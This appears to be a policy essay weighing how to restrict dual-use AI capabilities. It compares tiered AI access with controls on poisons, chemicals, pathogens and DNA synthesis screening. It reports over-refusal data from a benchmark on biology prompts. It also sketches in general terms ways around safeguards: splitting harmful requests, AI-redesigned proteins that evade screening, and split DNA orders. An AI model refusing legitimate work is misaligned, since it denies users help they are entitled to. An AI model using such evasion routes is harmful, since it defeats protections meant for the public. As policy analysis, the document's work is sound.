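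*ABC-Bench* (2026) suggests that developers stop models from helping anyone evade the safety checks on DNA orders, but let them help only some users design DNA fragments or run laboratory robots.

### Worst harm and added uplift

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers should set priorities by the worst possible harm. They want developers to test first for abilities that could help create a disease that spreads, because the harm from a toxin, however deadly, is "self-limited". They would assess abilities rather than rely on lists of named pathogens. A list is clear and easy to follow, but it can't keep up with new technology, and people who rely on it may stop looking for new dangers.

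Asking whether a tool could conceivably contribute to mass harm is a good way to decide what to test first, but as the only criterion it would restrict almost everything. A chatbot could contribute to a plague, but so could a microbiology textbook, which nobody wants to ban. Restrictions should apply only to tools that make mass harm noticeably more likely.

Uplift supplies this missing condition. *CyberDualEval* (2026) applies the idea to hacking by scoring a model's answer by how much of the remaining work towards an attack it would save. General security advice would score low and a finished exploit would score high, though both concern the same subject.

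But uplift counts only the help that goes to attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. That is a large uplift, but if the same model helps defenders fix the flaws first, keeping it from everyone indefinitely would make software less safe.

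Uplift also depends on who uses the tool. A novice can't do much with a protein design without a laboratory and the skill to use it, while an expert may need only the design. Trials in virology have so far been too small to show how much a troubleshooting model adds, so this criterion can't yet settle the virology case, where the answer matters most.

### Defence and repair

The offence-defence balance works best for the flaw finder. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with the older Opus 4.6 at turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but they think attackers could gain more at first if developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected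 companies and open-source developers first. Anthropic later reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

A protein-design model may not yet have a balance of benefit and harm to measure. Hanke and colleagues explain that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at attaching to human cells. Whether the benefit or the harm would be greater depends on how quickly people could turn each design into something that works. A chatbot has no single balance either, because it helps with thousands of tasks and the balance differs between them.

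A test based on reversibility separates hacking from epidemics fairly well, but it makes the flaw finder look too safe. An attack on a hospital's power supply could kill patients, and nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. Taken literally, the test would also be too strict, because a chatbot might help with a murder, and every murder is irreversible. Reversibility needs to be considered together with the number of people harmed.

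Published weights can't be recalled, whether the model is harmless or dangerous. This is a reason to test carefully before any open release, but it doesn't help to tell the four cases apart.

### When one model is all four cases

Real AI systems are harder to classify than the four cases. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss and several of its other models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, all beat the average human score of 40%. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) suggests that leading chatbots can find and operate protein-design tools for the user, who may no longer need to be a specialist. Mythos Preview can exploit software flaws, though Anthropic didn't train it specifically to do so. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

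The same skill can often be used for both benign and harmful purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The test's topics include tissue culture and troubleshooting failed experiments, which are also routine work for vaccine researchers.

Developers can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but this tends to remove harmless science too. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so changes aimed at one also affect the other, a problem researchers call "concept bleeding".

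Keeping the knowledge separate from the start may work better. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model on ordinary text and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each subject had its own small module. Texts on virology always updated the virology module but updated the main network only about half the time. After training, the researchers could switch off any module.

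With modules switched off, the model remained nearly as good at general text, and it lost about as much ability on the missing subjects as a model that had never seen those texts. One training run produced five versions, which would otherwise have taken five runs. The method still worked when the researchers labelled only half the texts by subject. The model then predicted text on the missing subjects about as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained without the labelled texts on those subjects.

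These results are promising, but 60% is still a lot of knowledge, and the largest model in the study had only five billion parameters. Roland and colleagues also warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". And because a module contains a subject rather than a kind of use, switching off virology takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

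### What a restriction costs

Anderljung and Hazell call the problem of losing good uses along with bad ones the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They measure it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

$$\text{value ratio}=\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average benefit of a use}}$$

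The targetedness ratio measures how well a restriction picks out the misuses, and how much it affects what it catches:

$$\text{targetedness ratio}=\frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on a misuse}}{\text{average effect on a use}}$$

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys.

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million honest biology questions, each worth $1, and ten malicious ones, each causing $10,000 of harm. The value ratio is 0.1. A filter blocks 60% of the malicious questions and 20% of the honest ones. Blocking a question removes its whole effect, so the targetedness ratio is 3 and the product is 0.3. The filter prevents $60,000 of harm but destroys $200,000 of benefit, even though it is three times as likely to block a malicious question as an honest one.

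A more precise filter could reverse this result. If it blocked only 2% of the honest questions, it would prevent the same $60,000 of harm while losing $20,000 of benefit. Many existing filters are much less precise. Most of the configurations that Wintermute and colleagues tested caught a smaller share of the hazardous tasks than of the routine ones. Blocking with such a filter would be worthwhile only if the total harm from misuse exceeded the total benefit of honest use.

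A possible catastrophe can also reverse the result. Suppose one of the ten malicious questions has a one in a million chance of leading to $10 trillion of damage. That adds $10 million of expected harm, and the product for the original filter rises from 0.3 to about 30. If the chance is one in a billion, the product rises only to 0.33. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody knows how to measure that.

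Restricting a capability is often a blunt measure, so Anderljung and Hazell would use it only when the harm is large, later measures such as punishment aren't enough, and the restriction can be well targeted. They think toxin prediction qualifies. A developer could host the model and block its most toxic results, while letting researchers who work on antidotes apply for access.

### Do we need an exact boundary?

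There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but some people are obviously tall. Similarly, explaining how vaccines work is plainly harmless, while an AI system that would design a pandemic virus for anyone who asked is plainly dangerous. A government could allow the first and forbid the second while people still argue about the cases in between.

A policy of openness can also make a principled exception for extreme dangers. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* objects that if Zuckerberg has to exempt biological threats from his strategy of openness, the strategy can't be very reliable for hacking either. But the exemption makes sense if people can repair software much faster than they can stop an epidemic.

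Some vagueness may even be useful. Anderljung and Hazell note that tax authorities tend not to explain exactly how they detect fraud, because people would then adjust their behavior just enough to avoid detection. A developer that published the exact rules of its biology filter would have the same problem.

Opponents reply that such limits expand. A developer gets terrible publicity if its model helps a terrorist and very little if it refuses to help a student, so it has a reason to make its models refuse more over time. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) found something like this in one model. They gave 19 models 141 biology prompts, in sets that kept the task the same and varied only the risk. They then scored how well each model told the levels of risk apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, without being any better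 at detecting dual-use requests.

One model is weak evidence of a general trend. Across all 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so developers have made very different choices. Three models didn't refuse even the prompts that Weidener and Brkić included because every model should refuse them. The model that refused most often also wasn't the best at telling the levels apart. Grok 4.20 was the best at that, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

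It is still reasonable to worry that restrictions will gradually expand, and that worry counts against keeping the rules vague. Secret rules are harder to evade, but users can't tell when the developer has tightened them. A developer could keep the details secret but regularly publish how much legitimate work its filters block, preferably after an outsider has checked the figures.

### Which criteria work best together?

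No single criterion classifies all four cases correctly. The best combination is uplift, the size of the worst harm, and the state of defence, with reversibility counting towards both harm and defence. This combination would justify restricting a capability if tests showed that the capability made a catastrophe substantially more likely, if defenders could not prevent or repair the damage in time, and if the restriction did not affect most honest uses.

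This combination would leave the ordinary chatbot open and restrict the flaw finder only until defenders had used it. It would limit virology help that brought someone closer to a contagious weapon, but not help with growing cells. It would also answer the charge of inconsistency, because a sample of a deadly virus greatly helps its owner cause a harm that spreads, and very few people have a legitimate use for one.

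A model's intended purpose and subject area still help in deciding what to test. Hanke and colleagues propose a review before training whenever developers expect a biological model to gain a dangerous ability or plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. They expect this to affect only a small fraction of models. Of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% currently have any safeguards against misuse. Most of these models pose no substantial risk, but nobody is required to check which ones do.

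Applying the combination still requires judgment. Linder and colleagues rate hacking requests on five similar scales, including how much of an attack the model would perform, how bad the attack could be, and how much the answer would help a defender. Their experts disagreed about some ratings, such as whether one task needed a practitioner's skill or an apprentice's. Attackers can also split a project into requests that each look harmless, so developers have to consider what a model makes possible over many conversations as well as in a single answer.

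The combination also doesn't determine how much uplift is too much. Two people could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether faster cures justify a slightly higher risk of a pandemic. Wintermute and colleagues call the acceptable level of risk "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms", and would set it differently for a public chatbot than for a service that checks that its users are scientists.

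## How do societies ration public access to dangerous materials?

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) considered how a free society should regulate the sale of poisons. He thought the government would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also bought it for innocent purposes, such as killing rats, and a ban would prevent those too. Mill objected to such bans on behalf of the buyer, not the seller.

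Mill didn't want the law to demand a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison, because that would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred milder measures. The seller would have to label the poison as dangerous, which wouldn't limit the buyer's freedom, because nobody wants to own a poison without knowing it. The seller would also record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the type and amount of poison, and what the buyer wanted it for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. British law had required a similar register for arsenic since 1851.

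Mill thought these rules would hardly inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse a poison "without detection". The threat of punishment should deter someone who would poison for an inheritance, but not someone who expects to die in the attack. Modern rules therefore use labels and registers for moderately dangerous materials, but require permission to possess the most dangerous ones.

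### Explosives: one chemical, three buyers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. Anyone can buy a *reportable* precursor, such as acetone, but the seller must report suspicious purchases. Members of the public may not buy or possess a *restricted* precursor above a set concentration. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*, the permitted strength should, where possible, still work for ordinary purposes but be significantly less likely to end up in a bomb.

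Hydrogen peroxide is a restricted precursor that people use in weak solutions to bleach hair.

| Strength | Hobbyist | Farmer | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 12%, up to 35% | Only with a licence, in countries that offer one | Yes, after checks | Yes, after checks |
| Over 35% | No | Yes, after checks | Yes, after checks |

If a hobbyist wants a stronger solution to bleach animal skulls, the licensing authority asks how he will store the solution, whether a weaker one would do, and whether he has a criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years, and the seller must check it at each sale and record the amount on it.

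A farmer who disinfects equipment with peroxide doesn't need a licence under the European Union's regulation. It treats anyone who needs the chemical for a trade or profession as a professional user, which covers part-time farmers with any amount of land as well as laboratories. The seller asks these buyers for proof of identity, the nature of their business and the intended use, and keeps the answers for 18 months. After a successful check, the seller can skip these questions for a year unless an order is unusual. The regulation distinguishes professional users, who buy for their own use, from sellers, so a farmer who sold peroxide to a neighbour would take on a seller's duties.

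Sellers must report suspicious transactions, significant losses and thefts within 24 hours. They may also refuse a sale if they have reasonable doubts about the customer's purpose, and must then report the attempted purchase, according to a European Parliament summary.

This system is weakest when a would-be attacker poses as a professional. Before he bombed Oslo in 2011, Anders Breivik registered a farm business, which gave him an apparently good reason to buy fertilizer. Under the current EU rules, which came later, a customer with a registered farm would still have a plausible answer to the seller's questions. Sellers therefore have to notice when an order looks odd for the business, and the regulation requires them to inform their staff about the rules.

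### Pathogens, radioactive sources and drugs

The United States strictly controls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls "select agents". The health and agriculture departments choose them by considering how much harm they do, how easily they spread, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. Tier 1, which has stricter rules, covers the agents that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy.

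A laboratory must register with the government before it can hold a select agent. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and the FBI does a security risk assessment of everyone who works with the agents, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A supplier needs official approval before sending an agent to another laboratory, and both must report any theft, loss or release.

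These checks are good at keeping strangers out but less good at spotting a trusted employee who turns dangerous. Bruce Ivins, for example, had worked in army biodefence for years before the anthrax letters of 2001. An FBI check can find a criminal record but not a secret plan. In 2012 the government began requiring laboratories to keep assessing the suitability of staff who handle Tier 1 agents. This gives colleagues a formal way to report worrying behaviour if they notice it.

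The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources by the injury they could cause. It divides a source's activity, A (how fast its atoms decay), by D, the activity at which that substance could kill or permanently injure someone if it were out of control.

| Category | A divided by D | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Machine for treating cancer with gamma rays |
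| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Equipment for photographing the inside of welds |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Fixed gauge in a factory |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone-density scanner |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Small permanent implant for treating cancer |

Under the agency's code of conduct, which isn't legally binding, countries should license the people who hold dangerous sources, keep a national register of at least Categories 1 and 2, and require holders to report losses and thefts promptly. Before exporting a Category 1 or 2 source, a country should also check that the buyer has permission to own it.

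Radioactive sources kept together count as one. Ten sources that each have a ratio of 2 add up to 20, which puts the group in Category 2. This rule works only if someone adds up the ratios. In 2016 the US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that its undercover investigators had obtained a licence for a fake company and then arranged to buy separate Category 3 amounts that together reached Category 2.

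American drug law considers medical value as well as danger. Schedule I drugs have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, so only approved researchers can legally have them. Schedules II to V list, in decreasing order of risk, drugs that doctors use, and patients need a prescription for most of them. Pharmacists can sell some Schedule V cough medicines without a prescription, but they must check the buyer's identity and record the name, address and amount, much as Mill suggested.

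Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep records and report thefts. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, even when the orders come from their most profitable customers. In 2017 the distributor McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle federal allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. Any system that relies on sellers to report their customers has this conflict of interest.

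### Do these controls work?

The best evidence comes from illegal drugs, because so many people use them that a shortage soon affects hospital and police statistics. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines what happened in 1995, when the American government shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, drug treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

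The effect didn't last. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Controls on a material can evidently do a lot of good until producers find another supply.

Producers can also change the material. *Epigenetic Regulatory Dynamics in Models of Methamphetamine-Use Disorder* mentions illegal laboratories that switched to new "designer precursors" to get around federal controls. Restriction can change who makes the drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organized crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the Czech market, which small producers had dominated, after the government regulated precursors. Overall arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly improve.

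Cutting off supplies is probably harder with methamphetamine than with terrorism in one respect, because meth makers have paying customers and somebody will spend money to replace a lost supplier. A lone attacker has no such customers and may give up or attract attention while looking for another source. But preventing terrorism can require a higher success rate. A rule that stopped 99% of illegal purchases would be a major success for drug policy, yet if the material were a contagious virus, the remaining 1% could cause a catastrophe.

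There is less evidence about explosives. In 2018 the US National Academies compared four approaches to retail sales of explosives precursors: banning sales to the public, licensing buyers, recording sales, and relying on voluntary measures. They didn't have the data to tell which would be most cost-effective, and they asked the Department of Homeland Security for a more rigorous analysis before the government chose one. Large bombings are rare enough that it's hard to tell whether a rule prevented any.

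Bostrom points out that restricting materials also can't work when the ingredients are everywhere. Hydrogen peroxide and fertilizer are common, but they are easy to weaken or to monitor when sold in bulk. Pathogens used to be easier to control because anyone who wanted a virus had to get a sample of it.

### Buying DNA by post

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can upload its sequence to a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Ordering DNA this way is the closest parallel to using a hosted AI model, because the supplier receives a digital request and has to judge both the request and the person making it before fulfilling it.

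*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the two main checks on orders. In sequence screening, software compares the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In customer screening, the company verifies who the buyer is and, if the sequence is worrying, whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. American guidance also asks everyone who transfers such a sequence to keep a record, according to the US health department's page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

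For two decades these checks were mostly voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a *Guardian* reporter in 2006 used an invented company to order 78 letters of the smallpox genome, out of about 185,000, and had them delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the episode embarrassed the industry, and several companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common precautions.

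In 2010, the American government issued voluntary guidance asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to make sure they could spot a dangerous stretch of 200 letters within a longer order. A 2023 revision lowered the length to 50 letters. The Biden administration then planned to make screening a condition of federal research money, but the Trump administration withdrew the plan in May 2025.

### What happened when researchers tested the companies?

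Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, report the best-known test of the voluntary system. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and in some cases of the gene for ricin, from 38 companies. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six of the companies sent the fragments.

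Only one of the 36 companies asked for proof that a third party had authorized the order, and it asked because it had detected ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the companies, the researchers tried eight of them again with undisguised influenza fragments, and all eight filled the order.

The companies had broken no law. American rules restrict genetic material that can produce the whole virus, but not the separate fragments, each of which is harmless. Several companies told the researchers that they had recognized the sequences but couldn't hold up legal orders without losing customers to less careful competitors. They also couldn't know what the other companies had sent. Unlike the rules for radioactive sources, the rules for DNA didn't require anyone to add up the parts.

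The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium objected that the companies knew the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened them correctly. These objections are hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of the pseudonym and the office address. They also don't explain the second test, because none of those eight companies belonged to the consortium. Esvelt founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers free screening software, so he has some stake in the demand for screening.

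In the study, voluntary screening didn't keep the fragments from a suspicious customer, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work to make a virus from them. Nearly all the novices in the Active Site trial failed at such work. Edison and colleagues think the 1918 virus would be unlikely to cause a pandemic now, because many people have some immunity from related strains, but they calculate that even a 10% chance of a pandemic would mean several million expected deaths.

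The test is also three years old. UNMC, an American medical centre, dates the tested practices to October 2023. But they don't seem to have changed everywhere since. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a 2026 strategy paper from IFP, reports that a company sent a short Ebola fragment to its authors' shared office in 2025 without asking any questions.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require people who receive federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by NIST, a government standards agency. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the rules will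 come fully into force in October 2027. An institution that breaks them could lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The manufacturer therefore keeps some control over what the machine makes after the sale.

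As NTI's title suggests, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the rest of the American market, but neither had passed by mid-November. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union is considering a law to require screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty, because they want American customers.

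Biosecurity experts have welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but see gaps in them. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these machines back but don't have to. Gronvall also points out that people can modify existing DNA instead of ordering it, and she would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but isn't sure that NIST will get enough money for the work.

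### A wall or an alarm?

Screening can be useful without stopping every order. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose that Sentinel Bio reaches the second target, and that an attacker tries five suppliers at random. The chance that at least one fails to notice the danger is

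$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

That is a poor barrier, but the chance that all five fail to notice is only one in 100,000, so somebody would almost certainly have a reason to call the police. The value of screening therefore depends heavily on whether companies report the orders they refuse, as the new American policy requires, and whether anyone follows up the reports. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless could avoid the others, so Joshua and colleagues want policies and company disclosures to leave that uncertain.

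Suppliers also have to update their screening software as AI improves. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two DNA suppliers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. According to Epstein and colleagues, the team then helped develop a software patch, and the tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders in a second attempt. A patch could address the problem because suppliers still had to process each order, so the updated software could screen all future ones.

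### Who pays for the checks?

Epstein and colleagues report that screening takes up a growing share of the cost of making DNA. Synthesis keeps getting cheaper, but companies still have to pay biologists to investigate suspicious matches. False alarms add to that cost and delay legitimate research. When screening is voluntary, less careful companies can avoid these costs and charge less than those that screen carefully.

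A law can remove that advantage. France regulates certain fragments of dangerous pathogens longer than 500 letters. Edison and colleagues found that when France drew suppliers' attention to this rule in 2024, the use of screening tools rose markedly among companies that served French researchers. The same companies had earlier turned down free tools. The researchers don't give the size of the increase, but it suggests that the lack of a penalty for not screening was a bigger obstacle than the cost.

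Some people in the field consider rules requiring checks on DNA purchases largely for show, because institutions already supervise most of the researchers who buy DNA. That is a better reason to make the checks quick than to abandon them, since they matter most for buyers whom no institution supervises.

Edison and colleagues propose a lighter tier of regulation for fragments of select agent viruses. Researchers would register online, enter the sequences they needed and explain why, but they would not need the inspections required for the virus itself. They would then receive a digital certificate that any supplier could check immediately, and a tracking system would check for orders split between companies. This is close to Mill's register, except that the supplier would see the buyer's registration before the sale. The proposal would add little work for honest scientists and would probably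 stop most outsiders, though not a qualified insider like Ivins.

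## Would tiers of access work for AI?

Rules like those for hydrogen peroxide could also limit access to an AI model's functions according to how dangerous they are. Everyone could use the ordinary functions, such as explaining how vaccines work. Verified users could also get sensitive help, such as an exploit to test their own company's defences. Only a few supervised institutions could use the most dangerous functions, such as help with the riskiest research on viruses.

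### Lending the tool without giving it away

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, provided the basis for this approach by pointing out that a model is both information and a tool. People can use the tool on the developer's computers without receiving the information, which is the model's weights.

Structured access requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who can use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used to diagnose patients can refuse access for that purpose instead of removing medicine from the training data. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy.

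Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an early hosted model from OpenAI. The company allowed generally safe uses such as extracting keywords, banned uses such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything.

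### Who gets access in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a consortium of companies and open-source developers called Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Amazon's cloud platform offered the model only to organizations on an approved list. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

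Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. IDM reports that each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Security workers can now apply for tiered access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above its standard service.

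| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, a description of their work, secure logins | Help with analysing malware, handling break-ins and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence of a genuine testing team | Help with authorized practice attacks, including exploits |
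| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review involving the US government | Help with testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from some models, but not the strongest |
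| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Security expertise and a defensive purpose | Fewer refusals from the strongest models, and access to specialized hacking models |

Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default for Mythos models is 30 days. European sellers of restricted chemicals keep records for 18 months, but those show only who bought what and why, whereas Anthropic's show what the customer did with the model. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't exempt anyone from the company's usual data retention.

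Anthropic offers the same model with two sets of safeguards for biology. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, answers medical and elementary biology questions but passes questions about research and development to a less capable Opus model. Scientists in the Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on biology. Anthropic developed the program with the American government, and only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched.

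Anthropic's announcements describe the participants as vetted professionals but don't explain how Anthropic vets them. The 30-day default for data applies to them too. In a separate programme that gives scientists free credits, Anthropic assesses each application for biosecurity risks, so it checks the project as well as the person.

Biosecurity researchers have also proposed grading biological data by hazard. Most data would stay public, but only approved researchers could use the most sensitive measurements of how mutations change a virus. This could help with open-weight biology models, because restoring abilities that a developer filtered out costs little but requires suitable data. Grading would work best for unpublished data, since nobody can recall genomes that have been in public databases for years.

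### How well does the comparison with materials hold?

Hosted AI is easier to control than a chemical in some ways, though not in all. A developer can watch how customers use a model and cut them off, while a shop that sells peroxide to a farmer can't see what the farmer does with it or stop it from working.

| Control on materials | Equivalent for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each substance | Grade each model | One model holds many hazards |
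| Check the buyer | Check the user's identity and work | It mostly holds, and a malicious insider can pass both checks |
| Record each sale | Keep users' conversations | Nobody records what people do with downloaded models |
| Add up small purchases | Link requests that look harmless separately | One developer can't see requests sent to another |
| Report thefts | Report stolen weights | A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place |
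| License imports | Restrict foreign models | People can download weights from abroad without a shipment to inspect |

The ease of copying matters most if the supervised institutions hold the weights themselves. Suppose that 50 institutions each have a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

If one of 50 institutions leaks a model's weights, stricter inspections at the other 49 can't recover the copies. A thief can also multiply a stolen pathogen, but needs a laboratory and some skill to grow it. Even trusted institutions should therefore use the most dangerous models through the developer's servers, where a stolen password works only until somebody notices the theft. Anthropic requires organizations with Red Team Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days.

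One model can help with viruses, hacking and homework, so the developer has to set tiers of access to its answers as well as to the model itself. This is more flexible than tiers of access to chemicals, because a scientist in the life sciences programme can get fuller help with biology while the hacking safeguards stay on.

Tiered access is also less secure for AI than for chemicals. Everyone who uses Fable 5.1 is using a model with all of Mythos 5.1's abilities, and only the safeguards keep them from the dangerous ones, whereas a customer who buys weak peroxide doesn't get the strong kind at all. Anthropic's testing had found no critical way around the hacking safeguards when it released Fable 5.1, but someone could later find one.

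A public release abroad could make all the tiers pointless. If a Chinese developer published a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone OpenAI had turned down could download it. Honest security testers would then be applying for access to capabilities that criminals already had. On current estimates of the lead time, such a release might take about half a year.

Tiers can allow for this by loosening as a model ages. OpenAI already gives Daybreak Blue members fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red.

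### America's unpublished rules

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the US government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests.

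The framework is officially voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. But A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives the government a role in choosing who gets early access, without any criteria for the choice.

On 12 June, the government imposed a much less selective restriction. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. They were unavailable until 1 July.

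A rule that treats people differently works only if the developer can tell them apart. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept the models running for Americans. But identity checks would also have made it easier to cut off everyone else.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. It was acting under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

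In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration still hadn't published the framework. Conner writes that this left open which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics with different politics agree that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that officials finished the framework in early August. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion about licensing in June.

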